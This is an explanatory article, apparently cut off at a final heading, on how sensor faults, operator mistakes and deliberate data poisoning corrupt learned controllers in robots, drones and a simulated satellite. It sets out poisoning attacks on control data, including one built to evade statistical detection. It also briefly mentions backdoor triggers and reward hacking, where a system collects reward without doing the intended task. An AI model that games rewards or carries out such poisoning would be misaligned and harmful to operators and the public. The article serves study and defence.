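# How faults, data poisoning and human error corrupt learning in cyber-physical systems

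## How physical machines learn, and where errors enter

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which computers sense and control a physical process. Examples include drones, cars, insulin pumps and water treatment plants. Many follow fixed rules that engineers wrote in advance, and *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that such a system can work well with little capacity to adapt. A growing number learn part of their behaviour from data that pass through sensors, computers and people. A sensor can drift, an intruder can alter a file, and a tired operator can press the wrong button. The machine then learns from the corrupted data, and because it controls a physical process, the result may be a crash or a spill.

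Here, "error" means anything that makes learning go wrong, whether chance, attack or mistake. A "failure" is behaviour that breaks a safety or task requirement.

### A robot that packs phones

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fleet of 96 two-armed robots that learned to pack phones. Each robot takes two to three minutes to put a manual, a cable, a charger, a case and a phone into a box and close the lid.

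The robot has one camera on its head and one on each wrist, and it measures the positions of its own joints. It sends these observations to computers in a data centre, which send back a short run of movements. The robot carries them out, and its next pictures show the changed scene. Engineers call this a closed loop because the controller's actions change the measurements it receives next. In practice, one machine contains several such loops running at different speeds. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives rough figures for a small drone. The camera takes 30 frames a second, while the map of the surroundings updates 2 times a second, the planned path 10 times and the flight controller 200 times. The flight controller draws on motion sensors that may run at 1,000 updates a second. Each part uses the latest values available, so some of the values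 it combines are older than others.

The phone packer records every attempt as a series of observations paired with actions, about 3,500 time steps and 1.58 gigabytes for one box. A human operator then marks the attempt as a success or a failure and resets the table. The software learns to copy movements only from attempts marked as successes. For each failure, it takes up to three seconds of footage from just before the end, looks for similar moments in successful attempts, and trains more often on those. An operator who marked a botched box as a success would therefore add its movements to those the whole fleet copies.

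Training produces a policy, the learned rule that maps what a machine observes to what it does. The policy here is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It first learned from demonstrations, recorded examples of a task usually made by a person steering the robot. Operators then watched the robots work and took over when things went wrong, and the model trained on their corrections too. Finally, the robots learned from their own successful attempts. Across five tasks, the average success rate rose from 36.3% after the demonstrations to 81.0% after the corrections and 97.3% after the final stage. For phone packing, the final stage raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%, in 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data.

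New versions of the policy go back to the fleet while data collection continues, and the robots running them produce the next round. This sequence of sensing, recording, labelling, training, deployment and retraining is the learning pipeline.

During one working day, Yu and colleagues logged 30 incidents on 22 of the 96 robots. Nineteen began in the computers or the network, nine in hardware such as joints, batteries and sensors, and two with a robot that was not ready. Together they took up 1.3% of the robots' time. The designers also worried about errors that are harder to notice than a stopped robot. If a robot's control program crashed and restarted while the data centre was still working out a movement, the movement would arrive late and the new program would record it with an unrelated picture. No alarm would go off, and the mismatched pair would enter the training data. Their software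 prevents this by labelling each message with the identity of the program that requested it and discarding replies meant for one that has crashed. They did not measure how much harm such pairs would do.

### Three ways of learning

In supervised learning the training data are pairs: an input x, such as a recording of a heartbeat, and a label y, the right answer, such as +1 for irregular and −1 for normal. From a family of possible rules h, the computer picks the one with the smallest average loss over the N examples,

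(1/N) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, h(xᵢ)),

where the loss ℓ measures how badly the rule's answer misses the label. In a neural network, picking a rule means adjusting the weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. Nothing in the formula separates a true label from a false one.

Behaviour cloning applies the same method to demonstrations. The input is what the robot observed, and the label is what the person steering it did. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) calls this the simplest way to learn a motor skill from demonstrations. According to *LeRobot* (2026), which presents a software library for robot learning, it also removes the need to design a score for the robot to maximise and reduces risky exploration. The phone-packing robots learned by copying even in their last stage, when they copied their own successful attempts instead of a person's. A policy trained this way copies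 whatever is in the recording, including a hesitation or a clumsy grasp. Its own small errors can also lead it into situations that no demonstration covers, and the operators' corrections help to fill that gap.

Reinforcement learning does without right answers. At each step the machine is in some state, meaning its own condition and that of its surroundings. It takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores what happened. The aim is a policy that makes the expected value of

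r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) describes this as trial and error, and adds that engineers commonly run it in simulation first, because it takes many cycles and because feedback from a real robot can be late or incomplete. The methods also combine: a robot often starts by imitating and then improves through rewards.

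One false label is a single wrong answer among many right ones, but a faulty reward formula changes which behavior is scored as good, so the machine may become very good at the wrong thing. In reinforcement learning, the policy also chooses the actions that generate its training data, so a bad measurement can affect both what data the machine collects next and what it learns from them.

### Sources and entry points

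The table shows the three sources of error against four places where an error can enter. "Measurements" are readings that end up in training data, and "runtime inputs" are what the trained policy receives in operation.

| Source | Measurements | Labels or rewards | Computation and stored weights | Runtime inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance faults | A gyroscope drifts while it records training flights | A noisy distance reading distorts a reward that software computes from it | A bit flips in the memory that holds the weights | Electromagnetic interference distorts a reading |
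| Deliberate manipulation | False GPS signals mislead a vehicle while it gathers data | An attacker adds wrongly labelled pictures to the training set | An attacker alters a model while a customer downloads it | A loud tone disturbs a drone's gyroscope |
| Human mistakes | A demonstrator wears a wrist tracker in the wrong position | An operator marks a failed attempt as a success | An engineer installs new weights with an old action convention | An operator gives the robot the wrong instruction |

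*Resilient Linear Classification* (Park, Weimer and Lee, 2017) gives the example of GPS spoofing and points out that encryption does not help against it. The receiver works as designed but records a forged signal. Sound can also corrupt a sensor, because a tone at the right pitch makes the tiny vibrating parts of a gyroscope resonate. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of resilience in cyber-physical systems, traces the effect from a false rate of turn, through the drone's estimate of its own orientation, to a controller that can no longer keep the drone stable.

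*Physical AI* gives two examples of human mistakes in the hardware and software in the middle of the pipeline. A misplaced wrist tracker shifts the recorded position of every fingertip, even if the glove measures the fingers perfectly. An outdated action convention makes the robot read the policy's output in the wrong units or on the wrong scale, so a correction the policy learned properly produces a different movement, even though the weights are fine.

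The error sources in these rows are harder to tell apart in the data than in the table. A technician's bad calibration and a worn sensor can leave the same constant offset in a recording. Bulusu also reports attacks in which the false values were statistically consistent with ordinary noise. Identifying the source of an error therefore often requires other evidence, such as a maintenance log or a record of who had access.

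The effect of an error on learning also depends on how long it lasts. Faults can be transient or permanent. Most of the phone packers' faults were transient, such as a dropped network connection or a low battery. But even a transient fault can have a lasting effect if it puts a wrong value into the training set, where the value remains after the hardware has recovered.

Errors also differ in direction. Zero-mean errors are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and they average to zero, while a systematic error pushes the same way each time. If a sensor gives the true value plus a random error with zero mean and a typical size of σ, the average of n independent readings is off by about σ/√n, so ten thousand readings reduce the error to about σ/100. If the sensor also has a constant offset b, the average approaches the true value plus b as readings accumulate. Collecting more data, the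 usual remedy for a poor model, therefore does not reduce a systematic error.

### From fault to failure

Dependability engineers, who study how computers go wrong and how to keep them working, use stricter definitions of failure, error and fault. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

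Faults, errors and failures form a chain that repeats from one component to the next. If the zero point of a drone's gyroscope shifts, the shift is a fault. It produces a wrong value inside the sensor, which is an error, and the sensor fails when it delivers that value. For the training computer, the sensor's failure is an external fault that causes new errors, first in the stored data and then in the weights. The drone may fly with those weights for months before it fails during a manoeuvre that they cause it to handle badly.

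An error may never cause a failure, because a backup component may mask it or the program may overwrite the wrong value before anything uses it. Avizienis and colleagues call a fault dormant while it produces no error, and an error latent while nothing has detected it. Both terms suit learned behaviour. A backdoor, for example, is harmful behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when a chosen cue, the trigger, is present. In their terms, the trained policy carries a dormant fault, and the trigger is the activation pattern that makes the fault produce an error.

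They use "error" more narrowly than we do here, only for a condition inside the system, such as a wrong number in memory. When an operator mislabels an attempt, they call the mislabeling a fault and the false label in the dataset an error. Here, both count as errors. Bulusu uses the word even more narrowly, only for a deviation in the machine's estimate of its own state.

### How earlier taxonomies divide the ground

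Avizienis and colleagues had already distinguished the three sources in the table: natural faults, malicious faults, and human faults without malice. They usefully split the last group into mistakes and bad decisions. A mistake is an action that the person does not notice is wrong. A bad decision is a deliberate action, such as skipping a procedure to get round a problem, whose consequences the person does not foresee. Their scheme classifies faults in computers generally, so it does not include the learning step.

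Research on machine learning starts from the training data. Park and colleagues sort earlier work into label errors, where the answers are wrong, and feature errors, where the inputs are wrong. Label errors may be equally common in all classes or more common in some. Some models of feature errors assume one error rate for all input variables, others assume a separate rate for each, and a third kind allows arbitrary changes to whole examples. Park and colleagues then show that changing features can have the same effect as flipping a label, because an attacker who can rewrite the features of a positive example can make it identical to a negative one. Their attacker may change up to a fixed number of examples in each class in any way, and they prove limits on how much of this a linear classifier can withstand. Designers had often tested learning methods only against random errors, but an attacker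 can choose the most damaging ones.

In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) sort failures by motive. They list eleven intentional failures, from poisoned training data to stolen models, and six unintended ones. The unintended failures include reward hacking, where a system collects its reward without doing what the designers wanted, and testing under unrealistic conditions. They do not list broken sensors or flipped bits. They define an unintended failure as one where a system behaves in a formally correct way but still does something unsafe, which largely excludes hardware that computes the wrong answer.

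*Robust Machine Learning Systems* (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, 2021) does cover hardware. It separates security problems, which an attacker causes, from reliability problems, which come from memory errors, variations in chip manufacture or the surroundings. It also classifies attacks by whether they enter during hardware design, training or use. Human mistakes have no clear place in this division. Bulusu comes closer to covering them by adding a third origin, besides accident and attack, for cases where the software's model of the machine no longer matches the machine, such as when a drone carries a new payload but its controller keeps the old settings. He also puts timing errors in a separate category. The late movement in the phone-packing fleet belongs there, because every value in it was correct when the computer produced it.

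None of these schemes covers all twelve cells of the table, mostly because their builders were answering other questions. Knowing the motive helps a lawyer or a security team, but someone diagnosing a misbehaving robot needs the entry point more, because it indicates which recordings to distrust and whether repairing the hardware will be enough.

### Damage to the policy and damage to a decision

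An error at runtime can cause a bad decision without changing the policy. If the tone that disturbs a drone's gyroscope stops in time, the drone flies as well as before. An error in training changes the policy, and the damage shows up later, even when the inputs are clean. When an attacker alters a single query, Siva Kumar and colleagues call it a perturbation attack, and Shafique and colleagues call it an evasive attack. Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the data from which a system learns. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on software that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, in which malicious samples at a poisoning rate of 8% changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients.

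Retraining on operating data removes the separation between training and operation. Whatever the machine sensed and did at runtime, including its errors, becomes a training example. Siva Kumar and colleagues give the case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned partly from its conversations. Abusive users made its later replies worse without access to the training files, because the system fed some of their conversations back into training. Tay was not a physical machine, but a robot that learns from its own operating data can be corrupted by the same route.

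Ordinary wear can also corrupt learning, without any attacker. Rubber pads wear down, camera mounts slip and motors run hot, so the same command gradually produces a different movement. *Physical AI* warns that retraining on every such deviation can teach the model to compensate for a deteriorating machine. In a shared fleet, the problem could spread. A phone-packing robot with a slipped camera may still close some boxes, and an operator would correctly mark those attempts as successes. Movements fitted to that one misaligned camera would then enter the data pool for 96 robots. Yu and colleagues test on robots that supplied no data, which should reveal a policy that works only on the machines it learned from, but would not show which robot introduced the error.

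*Physical AI* advises diagnosing a failure before retraining the robot. A loose camera needs to be tightened and recalibrated. If the robot repeatedly fails on an unfamiliar bottle cap that it sees correctly, that may justify new demonstrations. To tell these cases apart, engineers need a record of what the robot observed, what it intended to do, how the hardware responded, which parts and software versions it was running, and whether a person intervened.

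## One learned controller damaged in several ways

A single learning procedure can absorb one error without harm and turn another into a crash. The smallest example that shows this has one state variable. It is an invention for this text and describes no real machine, and its numbers keep the arithmetic short. The plant, the engineers' word for the physical process under control, obeys

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k),

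where x(k) is the machine's deviation from its proper position at step k and u(k) is the controller's push. Without a push, the deviation grows by a fifth at every step.

A program has to design the controller. It has the form of this equation but not the coefficients 1.2 and 1, which it estimates from separate one-step trials. Each trial starts at a random state x, applies a random input u that is independent of x, and records the next state x⁺. Over many trials x and u both average zero. The program picks the a and b that make the sum of (x⁺ − ax − bu)² as small as possible, which is the method of least squares. It then needs a gain K for the rule u = Kx. Under that rule the estimated plant multiplies the deviation by a + bK at each step, and the program sets this closed-loop factor to 0.5 by choosing

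K = (0.5 − a)/b.

Clean data give a = 1.2, b = 1 and K = −0.7. The deviation then halves at every step and is below 1% of its initial value after seven steps. For any K, the real plant multiplies the deviation by 1.2 + K at each step, whatever the estimates were. If the magnitude of this factor is above 1, the deviation keeps growing and the controller is unstable.

The table shows what four kinds of corruption do to the design, with enough trials that chance variation in the estimates is negligible.

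| Training data | a | b | K | True factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.2 | 1 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Noise on the measured state, with 25% of the signal's variance | 0.96 | 1 | −0.46 | 0.74 |
| Noise on the measured state, with the same variance as the signal | 0.6 | 1 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| Sensor reads four times too high, then gets repaired after training | 1.2 | 4 | −0.175 | 1.025 |
| Input logged with the wrong sign | 1.2 | −1 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
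| Attacker adds 2x to each recorded next state | 3.2 | 1 | −2.7 | −1.5 |

### Noise that averages out and noise that does not

Suppose the sensor adds a zero-mean random error n to its reading of the starting state, so that the program receives x + n. Because the inputs are independent of the states, the estimate of the first coefficient settles at

a = average of (x + n)x⁺ ÷ average of (x + n)².

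In the numerator, the noise n multiplies x⁺, which is unrelated to n, so the positive and negative products cancel. In the denominator, n is squared, and squares are never negative, so nothing cancels. If the variance of the noise (its average square) is r times the variance of the state, then a = 1.2/(1 + r).

The estimated plant is therefore easier to stabilize than the real one, so the gain is too weak. At r = 0.25 the controller still works, but it needs 16 steps instead of 7 to bring a deviation below 1%. The system becomes unstable at r ≈ 0.71. At r = 1, each step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, so it doubles in a little over seven steps. More trials do not help, because they only narrow the estimate of a around the wrong value.

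Noise in the reading of the next state is harmless by comparison, because it enters only the numerator, where it cancels. Random errors therefore shrink as σ/√n when they affect the outcome of a trial but not when they affect its starting point, even if the same sensor takes both readings and the error has zero mean in both. An engineer who knows the noise variance can correct the estimate by multiplying it by 1 + r.

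### Errors that matter only when they stop

The sensor that reads four times too high is a systematic error, and a large one. It reports z = 4x at the start of the trial and again at the end. Multiplying the plant equation by 4 gives

z(k+1) = 1.2z(k) + 4u(k),

so the program finds a = 1.2 and b = 4, and sets K = −0.175. While the fault lasts, this is the right answer. The sensor hands the controller 4x, the controller pushes with −0.175 × 4x = −0.7x, and the deviation halves at every step as it should. Any test on the machine in this condition will pass.

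Then a technician repairs the sensor. The controller now receives x and pushes with −0.175x, which leaves a true factor of 1.025. A deviation takes 28 steps to double, so a short test after the repair could miss the growth. A sensor that read four times too low would instead make the controller push too hard, with K = −2.8 and, after the repair, a true factor of −1.6. The deviation would then change sign and grow by 60% at every step.

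The wrongly signed input works in much the same way. If the log contains −u wherever the machine applied u, least squares gives b = −1, and the design yields K = +0.7. The controller then pushes the machine further in the direction it is already going, and the deviation nearly doubles at each step. But if the software that drives the motor also reverses the sign, the two reversals cancel and the deviation again halves at each step. Scaling and sign errors cause harm through a mismatch between training and operation, so correcting such an error in only one of the two creates the mismatch. Noise on the state, by contrast, produces a gain that is too weak whether or not the noise continues in operation. Real sensors combine several kinds of error, as in experiments that trained a satellite controller with a faulty gyroscope.

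### A shift that defeats every stabilising design

In the table's last row, an attacker has edited the stored trials by adding 2x to each next state. The edited records fit the plant x(k+1) = 3.2x(k) + u(k) perfectly, so the program chooses K = −2.7. On the real plant, this gain severely overcorrects, giving a true factor of −1.5.

A different target would not have made the design stable, because no gain that looks stable for the poisoned plant is stable for the real one. The gains that look stable for the poisoned plant lie between −4.2 and −2.2, while the stable gains for the real plant lie between −2.2 and −0.2.

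*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same thing happens in plants of any size. With several state variables, x becomes a list of numbers and the coefficients become matrices, so the plant is x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k). Under the rule u = Kx, multiplying each state by the matrix A + BK gives the next. The eigenvalues of this matrix replace the closed-loop factor. They are the numbers, possibly complex, that multiply certain combinations of the state variables at each step, and the controller is stable if they all have a magnitude below 1. In the theorem, an attacker adds δ times the current state to every recorded next state. If δ has a magnitude of 2 or more, every gain that stabilises the plant in the poisoned records makes the real plant unstable.

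The proof takes a few lines. The poisoned records fit one linear plant only, the one with A + δI in place of A, where I is the identity matrix. With any gain K, that apparent plant has the closed-loop matrix A + BK + δI. Adding δI to a matrix moves each of its eigenvalues by exactly δ, so every true eigenvalue λ has an apparent partner λ + δ. The designer has made sure that |λ + δ| < 1. By the triangle inequality,

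|λ| ≥ |δ| − |λ + δ| > 2 − 1 = 1.

Every eigenvalue of the real closed loop is therefore too large, when a single one would have been enough to make it unstable.

The result assumes that the plant is linear and does not change over time, that its inputs can steer it to any state, and that the sensors measure every state variable. The theorem also assumes no noise. The inputs in the experiment must vary enough for the data to determine A and B (control engineers call such inputs persistently exciting), and the designer must choose a fixed linear rule that stabilises whatever plant the data describe. The attacker has to overwrite stored states but does not need to know A, B or the method that will produce K, and never touches the machine.

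Digge and colleagues also show that 2 is the smallest shift of this kind with such a guarantee. Below it, the two ranges of gains overlap, and a designer may happen to choose a gain from the overlap. Smaller shifts can still make the plant unstable. In the scalar example the target factor is 0.5, so the true factor is 0.5 − δ, and any shift below −0.5 causes instability. An attacker who knew the target could therefore succeed with little more than a quarter of that shift of 2. Equal-variance noise moves the estimate from 1.2 to 0.6, a shift of −0.6, so in this example noise alone can make the plant unstable.

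Digge and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated chemical batch reactor with four state variables and two inputs, using 15 time steps of random input and a shift of −2. The design software reported success, and the apparent plant settled, but the real plant diverged with all four eigenvalues outside the stable range. Adding random measurement noise of up to 0.05 in either direction did not change the outcome. When they raised the noise further, increasing the shift pushed all the eigenvalues out again. These results come from one simulated plant and one design method, and they do not extend the proof to noisy data.

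### How conspicuous the change is

The scalar example uses separate trials because each state in a continuous run is recorded twice, as the result of one step and as the start of the next. An attacker who changed a state only where it appears as a result would leave an inconsistent record. Digge and colleagues say that the simple shift suits one-step trials, or data already stored as separate tables of current and next states.

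For a continuous run, the attacker builds the false data recursively, leaving the first state unchanged and tracking the difference Δ between the false run and the true one. At each step, the attacker finds a weighted sum of the recorded steps whose states add up to Δ and whose inputs add up to zero. The same weighted sum of the recorded next states equals AΔ, which is how the real plant would carry the difference forward, so the attacker can compute it without knowing A. Adding δ times the current false state gives the next Δ. The plant with A + δI could have produced the resulting run under the recorded inputs, and the theorem applies as before.

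Such a run can look very strange. With no input and a starting state of 1, the real scalar plant reaches about 6.2 after ten steps, while the poisoned record reaches about 113,000. In the reactor simulation, too, the false states diverged sharply from the true ones within a few steps, and Digge and colleagues concede that a uniform shift needs a relatively large change. They suggest that an attacker who could estimate which combinations of states lie closest to instability might need a much smaller change.

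The inequality in the proof also limits how well an attacker can hide the attack in a continuous run. If some combination of states in the real plant dies away on its own, its eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, and a shift of 2 or more must push that magnitude above 1. The false record will then normally contain growth that the real plant does not have. An operator who knows that a tank settles when left alone has good reason to distrust a recording in which its deviation keeps growing. The scalar plant is already unstable, so a shift of −2 produces no such warning. Its apparent coefficient becomes −0.8, the recorded deviation shrinks while changing sign at every step, and the design gives K = 1.3 and a true factor of 2.5.

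Checking how well the model fits would not reveal the problem in any of these cases, because the false plant fits the false data exactly. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) shows more generally that nobody can detect arbitrary poisoning from the dataset alone. Output data in unprotected storage is of no use for a design with worst-case guarantees. In the paper's remedy, the controller uses only the protected data until its own inputs have varied enough. It then uses fresh measurements to reconstruct some of the missing records, after which it returns to using all the outputs. Under certain conditions, it takes a finite time to match a controller that has the true model.

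### What earlier attackers had to know

Data-driven control methods design controllers directly from recorded data, and research on poisoning that data is only a few years old. Russo and Proutiere (2021) present *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* as the first analysis of the subject. Their attacker looks for the change to the data that does the most harm after the designer has computed the best controller for the changed data. The attacker solves this nested problem by gradient search, which finds a local optimum at best. The attack is limited in both the size of the change and the share of records altered, but in their simulations minimal changes could still make the closed loop unstable. Inputs that excite the plant more strongly normally lead to a better design, but they sometimes made the attack more effective.

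Digge and colleagues describe earlier attacks, including Russo and Proutiere's, as requiring knowledge of both the plant and the design method. This overstates what Russo and Proutiere's attacker must know, since it has the data and the designer's optimisation problem but no model of the plant. The newer result does remove the need to know the design method and replaces a numerical search with a proof, but it requires a larger change to the data.

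Targeted attacks can do damage with smaller changes to the data. *Adversarial Attacks to Direct Data-driven Control for Destabilization* (Sasahara, 2023) adapts a technique for fooling image classifiers. The attack computes how the closed-loop eigenvalues respond to each entry in the data, then shifts each entry in the direction that makes the plant less stable. It worked even when the controller learned from clean data had a large stability margin. *Adversarial Destabilization Attacks to Direct Data-Driven Control* (Sasahara, 2025) develops the method, and an iterative version of it, for the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard design that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs.

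Other attackers want the machine to adopt a particular behaviour. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems* (King, Do and Chen, 2023) describes an attacker who picks a gain, looks for a false plant close to the real one for which that gain would be optimal, and replaces the recorded states with a simulation of the false plant. The recursive method above works the same way, but with a uniform shift instead of a tailored false plant. In a simulated system with four state variables, the learner ended up with almost exactly the chosen gain. The attacker needed full knowledge of the learning process, and the false plant was not always very close to the real one. One coefficient went from 0.11 to 2.57.

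In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) changed only the recorded rewards, not the states or actions. In the scalar example, this would amount to keeping 1.2 and 1 and changing the target of 0.5. They prove that, for a learner with a finite list of states and actions, some set of false rewards will teach it any policy the attacker chooses. An attacker can lead a linear-quadratic learner only to policies that are optimal for some cost function. They also bound how much the attacker must change the rewards. This amount grows with how much worse the attacker's policy is than the best one. In the finite case, the largest change to any single reward need not grow with the dataset, although the total change does.

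All of these attacks happen before the controller starts operating. *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2022) studies attacks during operation on controllers that plan ahead from recorded data. It leaves the case of attackers with partial knowledge to future work. Defenders can also exploit the same weakness. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025) considers an adversary who must learn a system from its data in order to attack it, and a defender who misleads that adversary.

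*Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) examines whether statistical tests can detect poisoned data. One example is a noisy scalar plant with coefficients 0.7 and 0.5. The attacker replaces the log of random inputs with new random numbers from the same distribution. The false log passes every test that uses the inputs alone, but it is unrelated to the plant's behaviour, so the estimate of the input coefficient falls towards zero. In the example at the start of this section, this would make K = −0.7/b enormous. A test of whether the inputs help to explain the next states detects the attack. With 1,000 samples, the test statistic was about 233 for clean data and 0.15 for poisoned data.

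Russo then designed an attack to evade the tests. It maximises the error in the estimates while limiting the relative change in the recorded signals, the size of the errors left after fitting, their correlations over time, and the statistic that had revealed the false log. On a simulated plant with four state variables and 500 samples, limits of 5% still allowed an average error of about 2 in the estimate of A, and the monitored statistics showed no anomaly. That error is as large in matrix norm as the shift in the theorem, but it may not have the uniform form that the theorem requires. Russo also did not measure the behaviour of a controller built on the estimates. He recommends combining statistical tests with prior knowledge of the plant, and watermarking or encrypting the data.

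### Random mistakes and chosen ones

Older results in learning theory give exact limits for the simpler task of learning a yes-or-no rule that is wrong on less than a fraction ε of new cases.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied labels that flip at random, each with the same probability η and independently of the others. Take a candidate rule that differs from the true one on a share d of cases. It disagrees with a noisy label if the rule is wrong and the label right, or the rule right and the label wrong. The probability of that is

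d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The true rule has d = 0 and disagrees with a share η of the labels. Any rule that is wrong on a share ε or more of the examples has a disagreement rate at least ε(1 − 2η) higher, and this gap is positive whenever η is below one half. With enough examples, the rule with the fewest disagreements is therefore a good one. The number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so raising η from 10% to 40% multiplies it by 16. At 50% the labels are random, and no amount of data helps. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements may also take too much computing time.

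Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, analysed a harsher model that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had introduced. Each example has a probability η of coming from an adversary, who may supply any input with any label. Now learning is possible only if

η < ε/(1 + ε).

For a target error of 10%, the limit is about 9%. It holds for almost any family of rules and for any amount of data or computing time.

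A simplified version of the argument needs only one ambiguous situation. Suppose a robot is learning to judge whether a box is closed, and the lid sits in an odd position on 10% of boxes. Among 1,000 honest records, 100 show the odd lid with the correct label, "closed". The adversary adds 100 records of the same lid labelled "open". If the correct label were instead "open", the adversary could add 100 records labelled "closed" and produce the same dataset. No learner can tell the two cases apart, so whichever label it chooses is wrong for 10% of boxes in one of them. The adversary has supplied 100 of 1,100 records, or one in eleven, which is ε/(1 + ε) for ε = 0.1.

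Ten times as much data would contain 1,000 correct records of the odd lid and 1,000 false ones, which is still a tie. Random flips at the same rate would corrupt only about 9 in every 100 records of that lid, so a clear majority would still be correct. The adversary does more damage because it concentrates its false records on the one situation where they can decide the outcome, while random errors are spread across all situations and mostly occur where the right answer is not in doubt.

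*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that the malicious limit applies only to rules that always give the same answer to the same input. A rule that may answer at random can halve the best achievable error, from about 11% to 5.6% when the adversary supplies a tenth of the data. In the lid example, such a rule would toss a coin and be wrong half the time in either world.

An intruder with access to stored files has more freedom than Valiant's adversary, who gets a random share of the examples. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare that adversary with one who sees the whole dataset before choosing which examples to corrupt. If this stronger adversary corrupts a fraction η of the data, the lowest error a deterministic rule can achieve is about 2η, or 20% when a tenth of the data is false. Both models limit how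 many examples are corrupted, but not how wrong each one can be. The attack of Digge and colleagues falls outside both models because it changes almost every record, each by a fixed proportion of the state.

The tolerance for random errors also changes when the learner is a controller. Suppose the sign of the logged input flips at random in a share p of the trials. The estimate b then shrinks to 1 − 2p, the same factor that shrinks the gap between good and bad rules in yes-or-no learning. That learning still works because it only requires the true rule to come out ahead, but the controller's gain, K = −0.7/(1 − 2p), also depends on the size of b. Once more than about 34% of the signs are wrong, the gain is so strong that the true factor falls below −1. If p is known, dividing the estimate by 1 − 2p recovers K = −0.7.

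## A satellite controller trained with a faulty gyroscope

The scalar example had one sensor error at a time, but a real sensor usually has several at once. A gyroscope, which measures how fast a body turns, has most of these errors.

### How sensors go wrong

For one axis, engineers commonly write a gyroscope's reading as

ω̃(t) = ω(t) + b + d(t) + n(t),

where ω is the true rate of turn. The noise n takes a new random value at every reading and averages zero. The constant offset b, which engineers call a bias, stays the same for a whole run. The drift d starts at zero and wanders. *Using Inertial Sensors for Position and Orientation Estimation* (2017) gives the random walk as one way to model it:

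d(t + Δt) = d(t) + q√Δt · ξ,

where ξ is a random number with mean zero and variance one, and q sets the strength of the drift. After t seconds, the drift typically has a size of q√t. Averaging many readings does not remove drift any more than it removes an offset, because the drift grows in the meantime.

*Data-Driven Gyroscope Calibration* (2024) uses a fuller model that also multiplies ω by a scale factor and allows for slightly misaligned axes. A wrong scale is easy to miss because it has no effect while the machine is still. A stuck sensor repeats one value whatever the machine does. If that value is plausible, a check for out-of-range readings will miss the problem, although the lack of noise suggests a fault.

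### The simulated satellite

Zhang, Peng and Bai (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control Under Unknown Perturbations*, simulated a small satellite modelled on CAPSTONE, a real spacecraft of about 25 kg. In the simulation, an undiagnosed failure has left the satellite's antenna pointing the wrong way. A learning program, or agent, must turn the antenna to within 10° of its target, the limit for communication, and keep it there. The agent sets a torque of up to 0.1 newton metres on each of three axes ten times a second.

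The agent learned by reinforcement. Its reward rose as the pointing error shrank, with a bonus of 9 points for each step when the error was within 5°. It lost a little for using torque and 1 point whenever the error grew. If the satellite spun faster than 10° a second, the agent lost 500 points and the episode (one practice run) ended. The learning method was soft actor-critic, in which one neural network, the policy, chooses the actions, two others estimate the long-run reward, and the agent earns extra reward for varying its actions. The policy was a feed-forward network with no memory of earlier readings.

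For each type of gyroscope error, the researchers trained a separate agent for two million steps. They then tested each agent from six random starting positions, with the same type of error it had been trained on.

| Error | How the simulation produced it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A new random value at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.1°/s | Success |
| Constant offset | A new random value for each axis in every episode, with a standard deviation of 0.1°/s | Failure |
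| Drift | A random walk from zero, with q = 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 | Success only at 0.0001 |

Noise in the gyroscope did no measurable harm. The agent with the noisy gyroscope kept the antenna within 10° for 98.6% of the time, compared with 98.2% for an agent with a perfect gyroscope.

Zhang, Peng and Bai compare the tolerated drift of 0.0001 directly with the tolerated noise of 0.1, but this thousandfold difference overstates how much harder drift is to handle, because drift accumulates. By the end of a 2,500-second test, the shorter of the two lengths they used, q = 0.0001 produces a typical error of 0.005°/s, a twentieth of the noise. At q = 0.001, where the agent failed, the error reaches about 0.05°/s.

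When the researchers replaced soft actor-critic with an older method, the agent failed with noise. When they used soft actor-critic with an older reward formula, the agent kept the antenna on target despite the noise, but with many jagged swings. All three versions, including the original, failed with the constant offset.

They also trained second agents to imitate the successful ones. Under noise, the imitator kept the antenna within 10° 97.5% of the time, almost as long as its teacher. Under drift, the teacher managed 97.3% and the imitator 85.5%. The imitator lost about five percentage points even with a perfect gyroscope, so drift accounts for only part of that drop. The researchers trained no imitator for the constant offset because they had no competent teacher for it.

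This study was done entirely in simulation. Researchers at the University of Würzburg have since tested learned attitude control in orbit, as Space.com reports in *Orbiting satellite uses AI to reorient itself*. The simulated study is also only partly about corrupted learning. Because the fault was present in both training and testing, the results show whether an agent can learn to control a satellite despite the fault, but not how an agent trained with a faulty gyroscope would perform with a working one.

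### Why the offset was harder than the noise

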